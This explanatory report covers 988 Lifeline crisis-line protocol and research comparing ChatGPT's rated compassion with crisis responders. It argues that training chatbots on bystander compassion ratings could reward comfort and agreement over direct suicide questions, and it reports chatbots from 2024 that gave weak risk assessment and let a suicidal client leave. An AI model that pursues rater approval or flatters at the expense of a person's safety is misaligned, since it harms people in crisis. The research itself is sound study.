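# Crisis-line practice and outside ratings of compassion

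## What do crisis-line workers do, and how is compassion rated?

People phone, text or message a crisis line when they are thinking about suicide or are in acute distress. Its workers follow a crisis-line protocol, a set of required steps such as asking about suicide, assessing risk and planning for safety. In published comparisons, readers rated chatbots' replies as more compassionate than those of crisis-line workers. Do raters give lower compassion scores to the behaviours that crisis work requires? If so, would a chatbot trained on those scores learn to give worse crisis support?

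Researchers can study which replies readers prefer, what helps a person in crisis, and how training on a score changes a model, but evidence about one of these settles little about the others. Readers may like a reply whether or not it helps the person who receives it. Measuring readers' preferences also doesn't change a chatbot unless a developer trains it on them.

### The 988 Lifeline and its policy

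The US national crisis line, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, opened in January 2005 as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline and adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. According to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independent centres. A nonprofit called Vibrant Emotional Health administers it with federal money. The health-policy organisation KFF counted 23.3 million contacts from the new number's launch to March 2026 (*988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, 2026). KFF also noted that only about 200 of the country's 573 hotline centres belonged to the network in 2024, so the Lifeline's rules are a national reference point but do not bind every American crisis line.

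Those rules are in 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), last revised in June 2024. Each centre must have its own written policy consistent with it. The 2022 policy replaced earlier standards for assessing risk and an earlier policy on callers in immediate danger. Most of the definitions, and the wording of the required questions, are in a supplemental guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*. The policy was due for review in May 2026, but 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* web page still listed the 2024 version in late November 2026.

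### A conversation under the policy

A Lifeline conversation has three phases. The worker first makes a connection and checks immediate safety. The worker then listens to the person's story, fills in what is missing and works out a plan. Finally, the worker wraps up and offers follow-up.

Workers connect with help seekers (people who call, text or open a chat) through what the Lifeline calls active engagement, which means deliberately building an alliance with them. According to the 988 Lifeline's guide, a worker without this connection cannot get a full and accurate picture of the danger or expect the help seeker to collaborate on a plan for staying safe. The policy requires active engagement in every contact, so a worker who asked the right questions coldly would break its opening rule.

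The worker must also ask about suicide early in every conversation, even if the help seeker has so far talked only about debt or a divorce. The guide supplies two questions. The first is "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today?" Workers ask the second, "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?", to find out whether it is safe to keep talking or whether somebody needs help at once. They may use their own words as long as they get the same information. The Lifeline recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a written conversation.

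A direct question asks about suicidal thoughts, intent or plans using the word suicide or an equally clear one. "Are you feeling safe tonight?" would not qualify, since a person could truthfully answer yes while planning to die next week. The Lifeline favors directness partly because the person has contacted a suicide prevention service, so the subject is relevant. The question also covers "the past few days" because someone who is not ready to talk about today may be able to admit to a bad night earlier in the week. According to the guide, talking about earlier thoughts can build trust and lead to talking about present ones.

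The rule that workers ask every caller about suicide leaves little to their sense of whether the moment is right, because earlier studies found that workers often did not ask. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reported on 1,431 calls to 14 crisis centres that researchers had silently monitored. Workers never asked 723 of the callers about suicide. In 159 cases the worker knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a means, but in only 30 of them did the worker ask whether an attempt was already under way. Another team had followed up 801 callers whom centres had classed as being in crisis but not suicidal. Fifty-two of them reported having had suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of those said they had told the worker. These figures are about twenty years old and predate any common standard,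 so they don't show how workers behave now.

### Assessing risk

If the help seeker says yes when asked about recent thoughts of suicide, the worker must carry out a risk assessment to find out how likely the person is to attempt suicide, and how soon. The Lifeline now calls this a safety assessment. The new name came with more attention to the flow of the conversation, but the content is much the same. The glossary in *The Problem With 988* (2024), by Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline critical of 988, also treats the two processes as similar.

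The assessment rests on four core principles, namely desire, capability, intent and buffers. Joiner and colleagues set out what each one covers.

Desire is the wish to die or not to carry on, together with feelings that contribute to it, such as a sense of being trapped, intolerably alone or a burden to others. It is common among people who contact a crisis line, and on its own it is a weak predictor of whether someone will act.

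Capability is more worrying. It includes a lack of fear about making an attempt, access to a means, a specific plan and preparations. The worker also listens for past attempts, current intoxication, severe agitation and lost sleep.

The signs of intent are an attempt in progress, preparations such as giving possessions away, or a plain statement that the person means to die. The 2007 framework separated intent from desire because many people who want to die, and are capable of suicide, do not intend to act. The choice also rested on one follow-up study, in which the strength of callers' intent to die, measured at the end of the call, was the only factor that independently predicted whether they were suicidal in the following weeks.

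Buffers are whatever helps keep a person alive, such as a friend in the next room, plans for the future, religious belief or a sense of duty to family. Engagement with the worker, which bears on the question of compassion, is also a buffer in the framework. It means that the help seeker opens up and the worker senses that the two of them are collaborating.

Workers combine these four factors using rough rules, without a numerical score. Desire alone usually means low risk. Desire with either capability or intent means considerable risk, and the exact level depends on the buffers. When desire, capability and intent are all present, the risk is high whatever the buffers, because many people have died by suicide despite having buffers.

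Assessing risk this way could easily turn into an interrogation, which evidently worried the framework's designers. Joiner and colleagues wrote that assigning a level of risk "should not interfere with or take precedence over establishing empathic contact" with callers. Workers need not ask every question in turn, since a caller's own account often answers several at once. Under the present policy, they must explore the elements that the Lifeline marks as essential and take up the others when they are relevant. Joiner and colleagues built the framework from research but conceded that nobody had yet tested it as a whole. Outcome studies are needed to show whether the steps work.

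### Planning, imminent risk and the least invasive intervention

After the assessment, the worker and the help seeker make a safety plan. They agree on warning signs that a crisis is returning, ways of coping and distractions, friends and professionals to contact, and steps to make the person's surroundings safer. Ideally they write the plan down. The plan is meant to lower the risk after the conversation ends and in any later crisis. The guide bases the plan on what the worker learned in the assessment, so a person who described evenings alone as the worst time should leave with a way to handle them.

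For most help seekers, the conversation then moves towards its end, but some are at imminent risk. 988 Lifeline defines this as the worker's judgement, based on the information gathered, that there is "a close temporal connection" between the person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. If nobody acts, the person is likely to suffer serious harm or die in the very near future. Typically, the person states both a desire and an intent to die and has the capability to go through with it. The definition is meant to separate people for whom the worker has to act urgently from the much larger number who have suicidal thoughts and can make a plan.

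Even then, the worker must look for the least invasive intervention that can keep the person safe. The worker must try collaboration before coercion, include the person's own wishes in any plan, and consider every available alternative before asking for police, firefighters or an ambulance. For example, a person standing on a bridge is at imminent risk, but the guide directs the worker to try first to make them safer through the conversation. This reasoning goes back at least to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), which presented the person's cooperation as the surest route to continuing care and safety.

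Despite this preference, the policy requires workers to request emergency services, with or without consent, if a person at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress. 988 Lifeline calls this a last resort, and a supervisor must review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The review form has boxes for whether staff listened to the person's story, tried to include the person's wishes and exhausted the other options.

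The last phase is follow-up. Under 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers*, centers should offer two further conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours, with the first taking place one to three days later. The standards also give help seekers a right to a conversation centred on support, rather than an intake or screening for another service.

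### Who the workers are, and how they talk to people

Most of the centres surveyed in *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* had only paid staff. Leaders of 118 centres reported an all-paid staff, and leaders of 41 reported using at least some volunteers. *Evaluating the Experience of Teen-to-Teen Crisis Line Volunteers* describes a service that runs on volunteers, YouthLine, which offers peer support to adolescents in Portland, Oregon. Its volunteers are between 15 and 20 years old and have at least 65 hours of training, and supervisors monitor every contact.

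Training also varies a good deal among paid staff. KFF Health News, in *988-Hotline Counselors Air Concerns*, reported on a small survey in which most counsellors on the 988 line said they had trained for four weeks or less and did not think it enough. Studies sometimes describe crisis-line workers as experts. They have practised a particular kind of conversation, often under supervision, but many of them are not clinicians. The job also makes competing demands. *Working Without Faces*, a study of burnout among Slovak and Czech helpline workers, lists warmth, patience and emotional validation alongside rapid assessment of risks such as suicidality.

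About two-thirds of the Lifeline's contacts since July 2022 have been phone calls. KFF reports 15.8 million calls, 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats. Chats take place on the Lifeline's website and text exchanges on the help seeker's phone. GAO found that text volume grew by about 260 percent between July 2022 and September 2025, while call volume grew by about 87 percent. If a local centre does not answer, a call goes to a national backup centre after about two minutes and a text or chat after about five.

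The steps of the protocol are the same in every channel, but workers carry them out differently by phone and in writing. On the phone, a worker can soften a blunt question with tone of voice and can hear hesitation, crying or slurred speech. In a text exchange, both people have only the written words, and either may go silent for minutes without the other knowing why. The Lifeline therefore requires extra training for workers who handle chats and texts. A test that compares workers with chatbots using written replies resembles the Lifeline's chat and text service, but it leaves out the voice that most of the Lifeline's help seekers hear.

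### How people rate compassion

An outside rater, also called a third-party evaluator, is someone who judges a reply written to another person and is not in crisis. Raters are usually members of the public recruited online, though clinicians can also do the rating. The rater reads a message describing a painful situation and a reply to it, then scores the reply on one or more items, such as how caring it is on a scale from one to five. A compassion rating is a score for how caring, understanding or warm the reply seems. Researchers average these ratings over many raters and replies before they compare sources, as a University of Toronto team did in comparing ChatGPT with crisis-line responders.

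Instead of scoring each reply on a scale, a rater can compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. On a scale, two raters who think equally well of a reply may give it different scores, and a generous rater will score everything high. Choosing between two replies avoids that problem, but it does not record how much better the chosen reply was or why the rater preferred it. A rater who picks the longer reply may have found it warmer or more useful, or may simply have taken its length as a sign of effort.

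Suppose a man writes that he lost his job in the spring and can no longer see the point of anything. One responder tells him, over several sentences, how painful that must be, how much of himself he had put into the work, and that anybody would feel lost. Another says that this sounds exhausting and asks whether he has had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days. The Lifeline's policy requires that question. Its value lies mostly in what the man says next, but a rater who sees only one message and one reply never reads his answer or learns what he did that evening. An outside rating measures how a reply looks to a bystander at the moment it arrives. This may well be related to how the man himself would take the reply, but the method does not measure his reaction.

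Some raters may see the direct question as the most caring thing in either reply, because it shows that the writer took the man seriously. Others may dislike it, and we would need data to know which reaction is more common. A worker can always ask the question kindly.

### From a rating to a reward signal

Ratings affect a chatbot's behavior once a developer trains on them. People cannot score every reply a chatbot produces during training, since there may be millions, so developers commonly collect a large set of human choices between pairs of replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply raters would choose. The reward model gives each new reply a number, called the reward signal, which is higher the more the reply resembles those that raters preferred. The developer then has the chatbot write many replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the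 chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. Training would make the chatbot ask about suicide more often if raters tended to choose replies that asked, and less often if they tended, even slightly, to pass over such replies, even if no one had decided that a chatbot should stop asking. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, which don't record whether the person who wrote the message was any safer afterwards.

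## What did the comparison of ChatGPT with crisis-line responders test?

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), a University of Toronto team, tested whether people would find ChatGPT's written replies more compassionate than replies by humans, including trained crisis-line volunteers. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports four experiments with 556 raters in total, and in all four the raters found ChatGPT more compassionate. That finding looks robust, but it is weaker evidence about crisis-line practice than the comparison with "expert humans" suggests, because the responders were not doing crisis work when they wrote their replies.

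### The four experiments

The researchers used ten vignettes, short first-person accounts of five happy and five unhappy experiences. Raters read a vignette and then two replies to it, one by a human and one by ChatGPT.

In the first two experiments, the human writers were laypeople from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Ten of them answered all ten vignettes. Three graduate students and four research assistants then ranked the writers by how compassionate their replies were, and the researchers kept the five who most often ranked near the top. In experiments 3 and 4, the human writers were responders from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which run several helplines. All the responders there received an email, and five of them wrote replies to the same ten vignettes. The researchers checked these replies for quality and used all of them. ChatGPT, using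 a January 2024 version of GPT-4, produced five replies to each vignette. For each vignette, a rater saw one human reply and one ChatGPT reply, each picked at random from its set of five.

Raters scored how far they agreed with three statements about each reply, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it reflected the emotional state in the vignette, that it was compassionate, and that it was impersonal. The last score is reversed, so strong disagreement that a reply is impersonal counts as a 5. The compassion rating is the average of the three scores. Raters then chose the reply that better addressed the experience in the vignette. Because compassion isn't part of this question, a rater could find one reply more compassionate and still choose the other.

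The team preregistered all four experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. They later changed some of the statistical methods, but report that the original analysis gave the same pattern of results.

| Experiment | Human writers | Raters | Did raters know who wrote what? | ChatGPT's mean | Humans' mean | ChatGPT's lead, unhappy vignettes | ChatGPT's lead, happy vignettes |
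|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected laypeople | 54 | No | 4.08 | 3.50 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Selected laypeople | 197 | About half did | 4.06 | 3.60 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Crisis-line responders | 247 | About half did | 4.08 | 3.47 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 4 | Crisis-line responders | 58 | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

In Experiment 3, ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.08 for compassion and the crisis-line responders' replies averaged 3.47, a difference about as large as the standard deviation of either set of ratings. ChatGPT led by 0.83 points among raters who did not know the source of the replies, but by 0.38, less than half as much, among raters who saw each reply labelled as human or AI. When choosing between replies, raters preferred ChatGPT's 74 percent of the time on average without labels and 62 percent with them, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

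Experiment 4 examined why ChatGPT's replies were rated as more compassionate. It used six of the ten vignettes, labelled every reply, and also asked raters how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. ChatGPT scored higher than the crisis-line responders on all three: 3.23 against 2.99 for understanding, 3.54 against 3.24 for validation and 3.24 against 2.69 for caring. These scores accounted for part of ChatGPT's lead in compassion, but much of it remained unexplained.

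In every experiment, ChatGPT's lead was larger on the unhappy vignettes. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that people associate empathy with responses to pain, so a compassionate reply to an unhappy vignette stands out more. They also suggest that when someone shares good news, it matters more whether the reply comes from a friend, and neither ChatGPT nor a volunteer is one.

### One reply to a stranger

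The responders wrote a single reply to a written account, with no further exchange. Most of a crisis-line protocol depends on what the help seeker says next, so a responder who understood that no answer would come might sensibly set the protocol aside and just write something kind.

The researchers told the laypeople to write a compassionate response and asked ChatGPT for an appropriate empathetic one. The article calls the responders' contributions "written empathic responses" but doesn't quote the instructions they received. So it seems that everyone was trying to sound caring, and nobody was trying to find out whether the writer of the vignette was in danger. D'Cruz, who had earlier written in favour of empathic AI with Inzlicht, the Toronto study's senior author, raised a broader objection in a comment on Inzlicht's blog: studies that ask for a written empathic reply are asking people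 to perform empathy, and raters then judge the skill of the performance. On this view, a chatbot could be superb at performing empathy, much as it might be superb at writing a passive-aggressive letter.

The main text of the article describes the unhappy vignettes as depicting suffering and sadness, and does not mention suicidal thoughts in any of them. If none of the fictional writers hinted at suicide, little in the vignettes would have prompted a responder to ask about it directly, although the American 988 Lifeline would require its own workers to ask anyway. If one of the vignettes did contain a hint, some replies may include a direct question or some risk assessment. But the article reports no count of such behaviours, and an average over all the replies cannot show how any one of them affected the score. The main text also gives no figures for the length of the replies, which alone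 could have influenced the ratings.

The article describes its responders as volunteers trained to handle crises by telephone. According to Distress Centres' *helpline volunteer* page, which the study cites, applicants need no particular qualifications and complete a 40-hour programme that includes active listening and suicide assessment. This training is mostly for spoken conversation. In *Therapists React to Study* (Tobin, 2025), Alex Penrod, a therapist asked about the results, pointed out that people express much of their empathy through faces and gestures and may never have become as precise about it in text. Volunteers who do crisis work in writing would have been a closer match for a chatbot, and the same Toronto organisation has them. DCGT's *Volunteer Opportunities* lists a separate role answering texts for Canada's national suicide helpline, with about 25 hours of its own training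 and duties that include assessing the risk of self-harm and suicide.

There were also only five responders. With 247 raters, experiment 3 shows fairly precisely how people judge these fifty replies. It is much weaker evidence about crisis-line responders in general, or even about the other volunteers in Toronto, because the five were the ones who answered an email. Fixing this would take more responders rather than more raters.

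The raters were bystanders. Ovsyannikova and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that the findings may not hold for people who receive the replies themselves. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) partly tested this in one of its four experiments. In it, 195 American students imagined themselves in situations from the Toronto study, chose whether to hear from a human or an AI, and then read and rated a reply from the source they had picked. The replies also came from the Toronto study, and the human ones included both responders' and laypeople's. The students chose the human 62 percent of the time. They still rated the AI replies higher, but only by 0.18 points for empathy and 0.21 for how heard they felt.

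That lead is small. Wenger and colleagues found leads of at least 0.83 points in two similar experiments where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and they think the difference is due to the better human replies from Toronto. It may also matter that the students in this experiment read the replies as if they were meant for them. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and because it pooled the responders with the laypeople, it doesn't show how the responders did on their own. The students were also only imagining a bad day, which is very different from having one.

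### Trained responders and selected laypeople

The Toronto study had two groups of human writers, trained crisis-line responders and selected laypeople without crisis training. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared the two groups directly in a supplementary analysis. Raters judged the laypeople's replies no less compassionate than the responders' and had no preference between the two groups' replies.

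This could mean that crisis work suppresses displayed warmth. Perhaps volunteers learn to listen more than they talk and to avoid telling people how they feel, and this restraint seems less warm in writing. The article leans towards a version of this idea in which time pressure, severe cases and competing demands may wear down crisis-line workers' capacity to express empathy. That explanation fits the task poorly, because no caller was waiting while a volunteer wrote a reply to a stranger's good news. Exhaustion from the lines might carry over into a writing exercise, but the study did not measure how tired anybody was.

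The other possibility is that training makes little difference to a reply of this kind. Much of what a volunteer learns is what to do next, such as how to follow up on an evasive answer or when to bring in a supervisor, and a single message leaves almost no room to show it.

The supplementary comparison doesn't show which of these readings is right, partly because it included only the best five of ten laypeople but all five responders who took part. If the researchers had kept all ten laypeople, that group's average would presumably have been lower, and the responders might have scored higher than them. But helpline volunteers select themselves, and Distress Centres ask them for "a kind and caring heart" before training starts. To show that training suppresses warmth, researchers would need replies from the same volunteers before and after training, or at least from similar people who had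 applied but not yet started. With five writers in each group, a modest effect in either direction could also go undetected.

The split between happy and unhappy vignettes is better evidence. If protocol behaviours lowered the responders' ratings, they should have done so mainly on the unhappy vignettes, where there is something to assess. Experiments 2 and 3 had nearly the same design apart from the human writers, so their results can be compared. On unhappy vignettes, ChatGPT outscored the laypeople by 0.67 points and the responders by 0.71. On happy vignettes, it outscored the laypeople by 0.24 and the responders by 0.51. The responders therefore did worse against ChatGPT than the laypeople did almost entirely in their replies to good news, where nobody needs a risk assessment.

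This contrast should not carry too much weight, because the two experiments used different raters and the article does not test it. But it runs against the idea that asking about danger lowered the responders' ratings. If the pattern is real, it suggests a more general cause in their manner, maybe a steadiness that suits a distress call but works a little less well when somebody has good news to share.

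A study of licensed mental health professionals mostly supports the view that training doesn't show in short written replies. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) collected replies that laypeople, professionals and chatbots wrote to victims of verbal harassment. The harassment ranged from an insult to a message telling the victim that they deserved to die. Each of 431 people then read one scenario and rated replies to it. The professionals scored slightly higher than the laypeople on perspective-taking, meaning how well a reply grasped the victim's situation (4.23 against 4.11), but lower on emotional validation (4.07 against 4.38). Chatbot replies scored higher than both groups' replies on both measures, with 4.95 for perspective-taking and 5.25 for emotional validation.

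The lower score for validation gives some support to the suppression reading, but the professionals' training did show in their advice. About 44 percent of the coping strategies they suggested involved acting on the problem, such as reporting the harasser or looking for support, compared with about 26 percent for laypeople, who mostly recommended ignoring or blocking the harasser. So trained people may write different things without seeming any warmer. The parallel with Toronto is loose, though, because harassment is not a suicidal crisis and these professionals were not following a crisis-line protocol.

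### Explaining the lead without the protocol

ChatGPT also beat the selected laypeople, who had no protocol to follow. It led them by 0.46 points in experiment 2 and led the responders by 0.61 points in experiment 3. Whatever produced the first lead probably contributed to the second. That leaves perhaps 0.15 points that might be related to crisis training, but the direct comparison of the two human groups did not find a difference between them.

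The Toronto finding is not unusual. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite one review in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI over human writers on empathy, and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. They think this is because chatbots have learned a formula that people like. They broke replies to 101 Reddit posts into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, giving advice or asking a question. Around nine in ten chatbot replies, and 61 percent of replies by people with a background in psychology, contained the same opening sequence. It restates what the person said and validates the feeling behind it before moving on to advice or information. Raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the three chatbots between 4.14 and 4.20. The human replies were on average at least as long as the chatbots',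 so brevity can't explain this gap.

If ChatGPT used the same formula in the Toronto study, it could have scored higher simply by doing more of what raters like, without raters marking the responders down for anything they did. This is conjecture, since Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed a different set of replies. It fits ChatGPT's lead on understanding and validation in experiment 4, but less obviously its larger lead on caring. Ovsyannikova, the study's lead author, who had volunteered on a crisis line, gave a different explanation in the University of Toronto news item *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, crediting ChatGPT with picking up fine details and staying objective. Neither explanation attributes any of the result to the protocol.

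However, Ovsyannikova and colleagues say that ChatGPT's replies seemed more understanding partly because they asked for more details. If so, raters did not object to questions in general. It is less clear how often ChatGPT asked questions, because Gueorguieva and colleagues found them in only about 6 percent of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model. It is also much easier to like a reply that invites someone to say more about a hard week than one that asks whether they plan to die.

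The Toronto study is therefore very weak evidence that raters mark down protocol behaviours. Raters preferred ChatGPT's replies to those of people with crisis training, which is compatible with such a penalty. But it is just as compatible with no penalty, or with raters who would have given the responders extra credit if they had asked a direct question. The study compared sources of empathy, as the researchers intended. A test of how raters treat a direct question would need to show them replies that differ in whether they contain one.

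## Which crisis-line behaviours does a compassion score credit or penalise?

The wording of the rating scales gives a rough idea of what such a test might find, because a reply gains points mostly for what a scale covers. The three statements behind the Toronto compassion rating don't mention safety or any particular behaviour, so raters can give full marks for asking about suicide if they think it compassionate, or mark the reply down as impersonal if they find the question clinical.

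The fourth Toronto experiment used more specific scores for understanding, validation and caring. Each score was based on three statements, and the nine together measured what the researchers call responsiveness. For understanding, raters judged whether a reply paraphrased the experience, asked further about it and expressed understanding. For validation, they judged whether it agreed with the person, validated their feelings and used exclamations or judgements. For caring, they judged whether it expressed empathy or emotion, offered support, concern or comfort, and showed that the writer shared in the outcome.

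The compassion rating does not include these nine scores, but Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that responsiveness strongly predicted it. The nine statements are therefore a fair guide to what raters reward, but an imperfect one, because someone who likes a reply will tend to score it higher on every statement, including those about things it barely does.

### A scale made for couples

The nine behaviours come from a coding guide that Maisel, Gable and Strachman created to study romantic partners in *Responsive behaviors in good times and in bad* (2008). They asked 88 students in California to read short stories in which one member of a couple tells the other some news, and to list supportive things the partner might do. The news was either good (a high exam score or a friend moving to the same university) or bad (a poor result in a class or a fight with a friend). The researchers used existing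 theory about intimacy to help sort the students' 1,654 suggestions into 19 behaviours. They then used the guide to code videos of 79 dating couples.

Nobody in those stories was in danger, so the students had no reason to suggest asking about a suicide plan or putting pills out of reach. Their suggestions suit a partner better than a crisis worker. In the guide, agreement includes taking the person's side and telling them they were right, and offering help means something like helping them study for the next exam.

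Even among couples, these behaviours explained only a modest part of how responsive a partner seemed, so a reply can show many of them and still leave its reader feeling unsupported. In the discussions where the link was closest, which were all about good news, the coders' second-by-second counts accounted for 9.6 percent of the variation in perceived responsiveness, and their overall impressions for 17.2 percent. When the news was bad, the second-by-second counts were informative only once Maisel and colleagues took into account the self-esteem of the person sharing it.

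### The protocol against the items

The table matches the main protocol behaviours to the twelve statements, three for compassion and nine for responsiveness. These matches are judgements, because the Toronto study did not score protocol behaviours separately.

| What the worker does | Statements that could raise the score | Statements that could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling in the person's own terms | Reflects the emotional state; paraphrases; expresses understanding; validates feelings | None |
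| Asks for more of the person's story | Asks further about the experience | None |
| Asks directly about suicide | Asks further about the experience; offers concern | Impersonal, if it sounds scripted |
| Asks about plans, means and past attempts | Asks further, if the rater counts these as part of the experience | Impersonal, if it sounds like a form |
| Starts a safety plan | Offers support; shares in the outcome, if the worker plans together with the person | Impersonal, if it sounds like a checklist |
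| Declines to agree that things are hopeless | None | Agrees with the person |

A compassion score would credit curiosity and much of what the Lifeline calls active engagement. Asking directly about suicide probably earns something too, at least from a rater who regards suicidal thoughts as part of the caller's experience. But it earns no more than any other question, and a reply that asks how the funeral went can get full marks for asking a further question.

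"Agrees with the person" is the only statement that a good crisis reply will often have to fail. If a man writes that his children would be better off without him, the worker has to acknowledge his pain without accepting his conclusion, and a rater who takes the statement literally will mark the reply down. The Toronto scale classes agreement as validation, but agreeing with someone's view of their own worth endorses that view, which goes well beyond validating a feeling.

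No statement is about assessing how much danger a person is in or keeping them safe. A sentence about removing the means of suicide may therefore add nothing to the score, but it lowers the score only if raters dislike it or it displaces a sentence that would have scored. Such displacement matters most in a short text message, where a worker who writes two sentences about risk may have room for only one of comfort.

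### Two replies to the same message

Suppose a woman writes that her mother died a year ago, that everyone else has moved on, and that she is tired of pretending it will get better. One reply mainly comforts her:

> I'm so sorry about your mum. A year isn't long, and of course you feel hopeless when everyone around you has carried on as if nothing happened. That's awful. You've been so strong, and I'm here with you.

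Another acknowledges the feeling and then asks about suicide, using the Lifeline's wording:

> I'm sorry about your mum. A year of pretending to be all right while everyone else moves on sounds exhausting. When things feel this hopeless, some people think about suicide. Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today?

The replies are almost equally long, so length should make little difference. The scores below are invented to show how someone who finds the direct question slightly clinical might fill in the two 1-to-5 scales.

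| Statement | Comforting reply | Reply with the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects the emotional state | 5 | 4 |
| Is compassionate | 5 | 4 |
| Is impersonal (reversed) | 4 | 3 |
| Compassion rating (average of the three above) | 4.67 | 3.67 |
| Paraphrases the experience | 3 | 4 |
| Asks further about it | 1 | 4 |
| Expresses understanding | 5 | 4 |
| Agrees with the person | 4 | 2 |
| Validates the feelings | 5 | 4 |
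| Uses exclamations or judgements | 4 | 2 |
| Expresses empathy or emotion | 5 | 4 |
| Offers support, concern or comfort | 5 | 3 |
| Shares in the outcome | 4 | 1 |
| Responsiveness (average of the nine above) | 4.00 | 3.11 |

The comforting reply scores higher on both scales, but its lead on compassion depends almost entirely on how the rater interprets one sentence. Another rater might think asking was the kindest thing anyone could have done and give the second reply 5 on all three compassion statements, which would put it ahead by 5.00 to 4.67.

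The ranking on responsiveness is harder to reverse. If the admiring rater also gives the second reply 5 for asking further, understanding, empathy and concern, its average rises to 3.67. That is still below the first reply's 4.00, because the second reply doesn't agree with the woman, exclaim or say that anyone will share in what happens to her. If the worker kept the question but added a sentence such as "I'd like to work out tonight with you", the score for sharing might rise from 1 to 4, and the two replies would tie.

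The same question can also raise a reply's rating on one scale and lower it on the other. If the worker deleted it, the rater in the table would presumably find the reply less impersonal and raise its compassion rating, but would lower its responsiveness from 3.11 to 2.78 because the reply no longer asks anything. If the worker replaced the question with "What was she like?", the reply would keep its credit for asking further and would probably sound warmer, but the worker would not find out whether the woman was thinking of killing herself.

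### What therapists and chatbots did with a suicidal client

Invented replies can show what a scale allows, but trained people may not write like the second reply. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, collected replies from 17 licensed therapists with 3 to 49 years of experience. Each therapist answered two fictional clients, one message at a time, as if texting a real person. One client was caught in a conflict between his girlfriend and his family. The other described depression and social anxiety, and then suicidal thoughts. The researchers sent the same messages to the May 2024 versions of seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and two companion apps, Pi and Replika. The clients' messages followed a fixed script, which made the comparison fair but meant that a good question never changed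 the client's next message.

Two coders labelled the messages using an established list of therapeutic techniques. Over the two conversations, the therapists asked for more detail an average of 6.6 times and the chatbots 3.4 times. The chatbots made more suggestions (7.4 against 3.0), gave more reassurance (1.6 against 0.2), more often affirmed something positive about the client (2.3 against 0.8) and taught more about psychology. There was no reliable difference in how often the two groups expressed sympathy or named the client's feelings. The chatbots wrote more than three times as many words and so had more room for every technique, which makes their higher counts less impressive than the therapists' higher count for asking.

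The therapists' habit of asking further questions would earn points on one item of the Toronto scale, while reassurance and affirmation could earn points on several items under validation and caring. A chatbot that reassures and affirms might therefore outscore a therapist even if raters did not object to the therapist's questions. Scholich and colleagues did not collect compassion ratings, so this is an inference from the wording of the scale.

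The therapists read conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika and commented aloud, without being told which was which. They thought the chatbots were good at validating, expressing empathy and reflecting a client's thoughts back. One said that ChatGPT's opening to the client with family trouble sounded very similar to what a therapist would say.

The therapists were much less happy with the replies to suicidal thoughts, mainly because of poor risk assessment. One described risk assessment as very blunt, with the therapist asking whether the client has a plan, the means to carry it out, someone to talk to and a safety plan. Another would have asked about past attempts and intent. The therapists considered replies such as Pi's "please don't do that" unhelpful, although a worried friend might write something similar.

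The therapists also thought the chatbots were directive at the wrong times. The chatbots told the first client what to do about his family, where a therapist would have helped him think it through, but became tentative when the second client was in danger. One therapist wanted the chatbot to tell the client to go to an emergency room, or to ask permission to call 911, instead of inviting the client to consider a hotline. Another objected that Pi accepted the client's promise to go and let the conversation end, when a human therapist would have stayed until help was in place. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific phone number, and two of those gave it late.

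The therapists' rankings loosely support this. They preferred the conversational tone of the companion apps to ChatGPT's, which one therapist called robotic. For the client with family trouble, they ranked Pi first and ChatGPT last, though the differences could be due to chance. For the suicidal client, they ranked ChatGPT clearly first. The study does not explain the reversal, but tone alone would not have produced it.

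These therapists were not crisis-line workers, and knowing that they were judging chatbots might have made them stricter. The chatbots they judged are also old. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes 150 conversations with each chatbot it tested, opening with statements that ranged from a wish never to wake up to an intention to die that day. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in the opening phase of every conversation. That is a clear improvement on 2024, but a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline without asking about the danger they are in.

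### Do professionals lose points for their manner?

The harassment study by Bergner and colleagues comes closer to showing that professional habits can lower ratings. Professionals scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than laypeople on emotional validation. The researchers tentatively suggest that this may reflect professional norms that put understanding and problem-solving ahead of explicit validation. If so, similar restraint might also lower crisis-line workers' scores.

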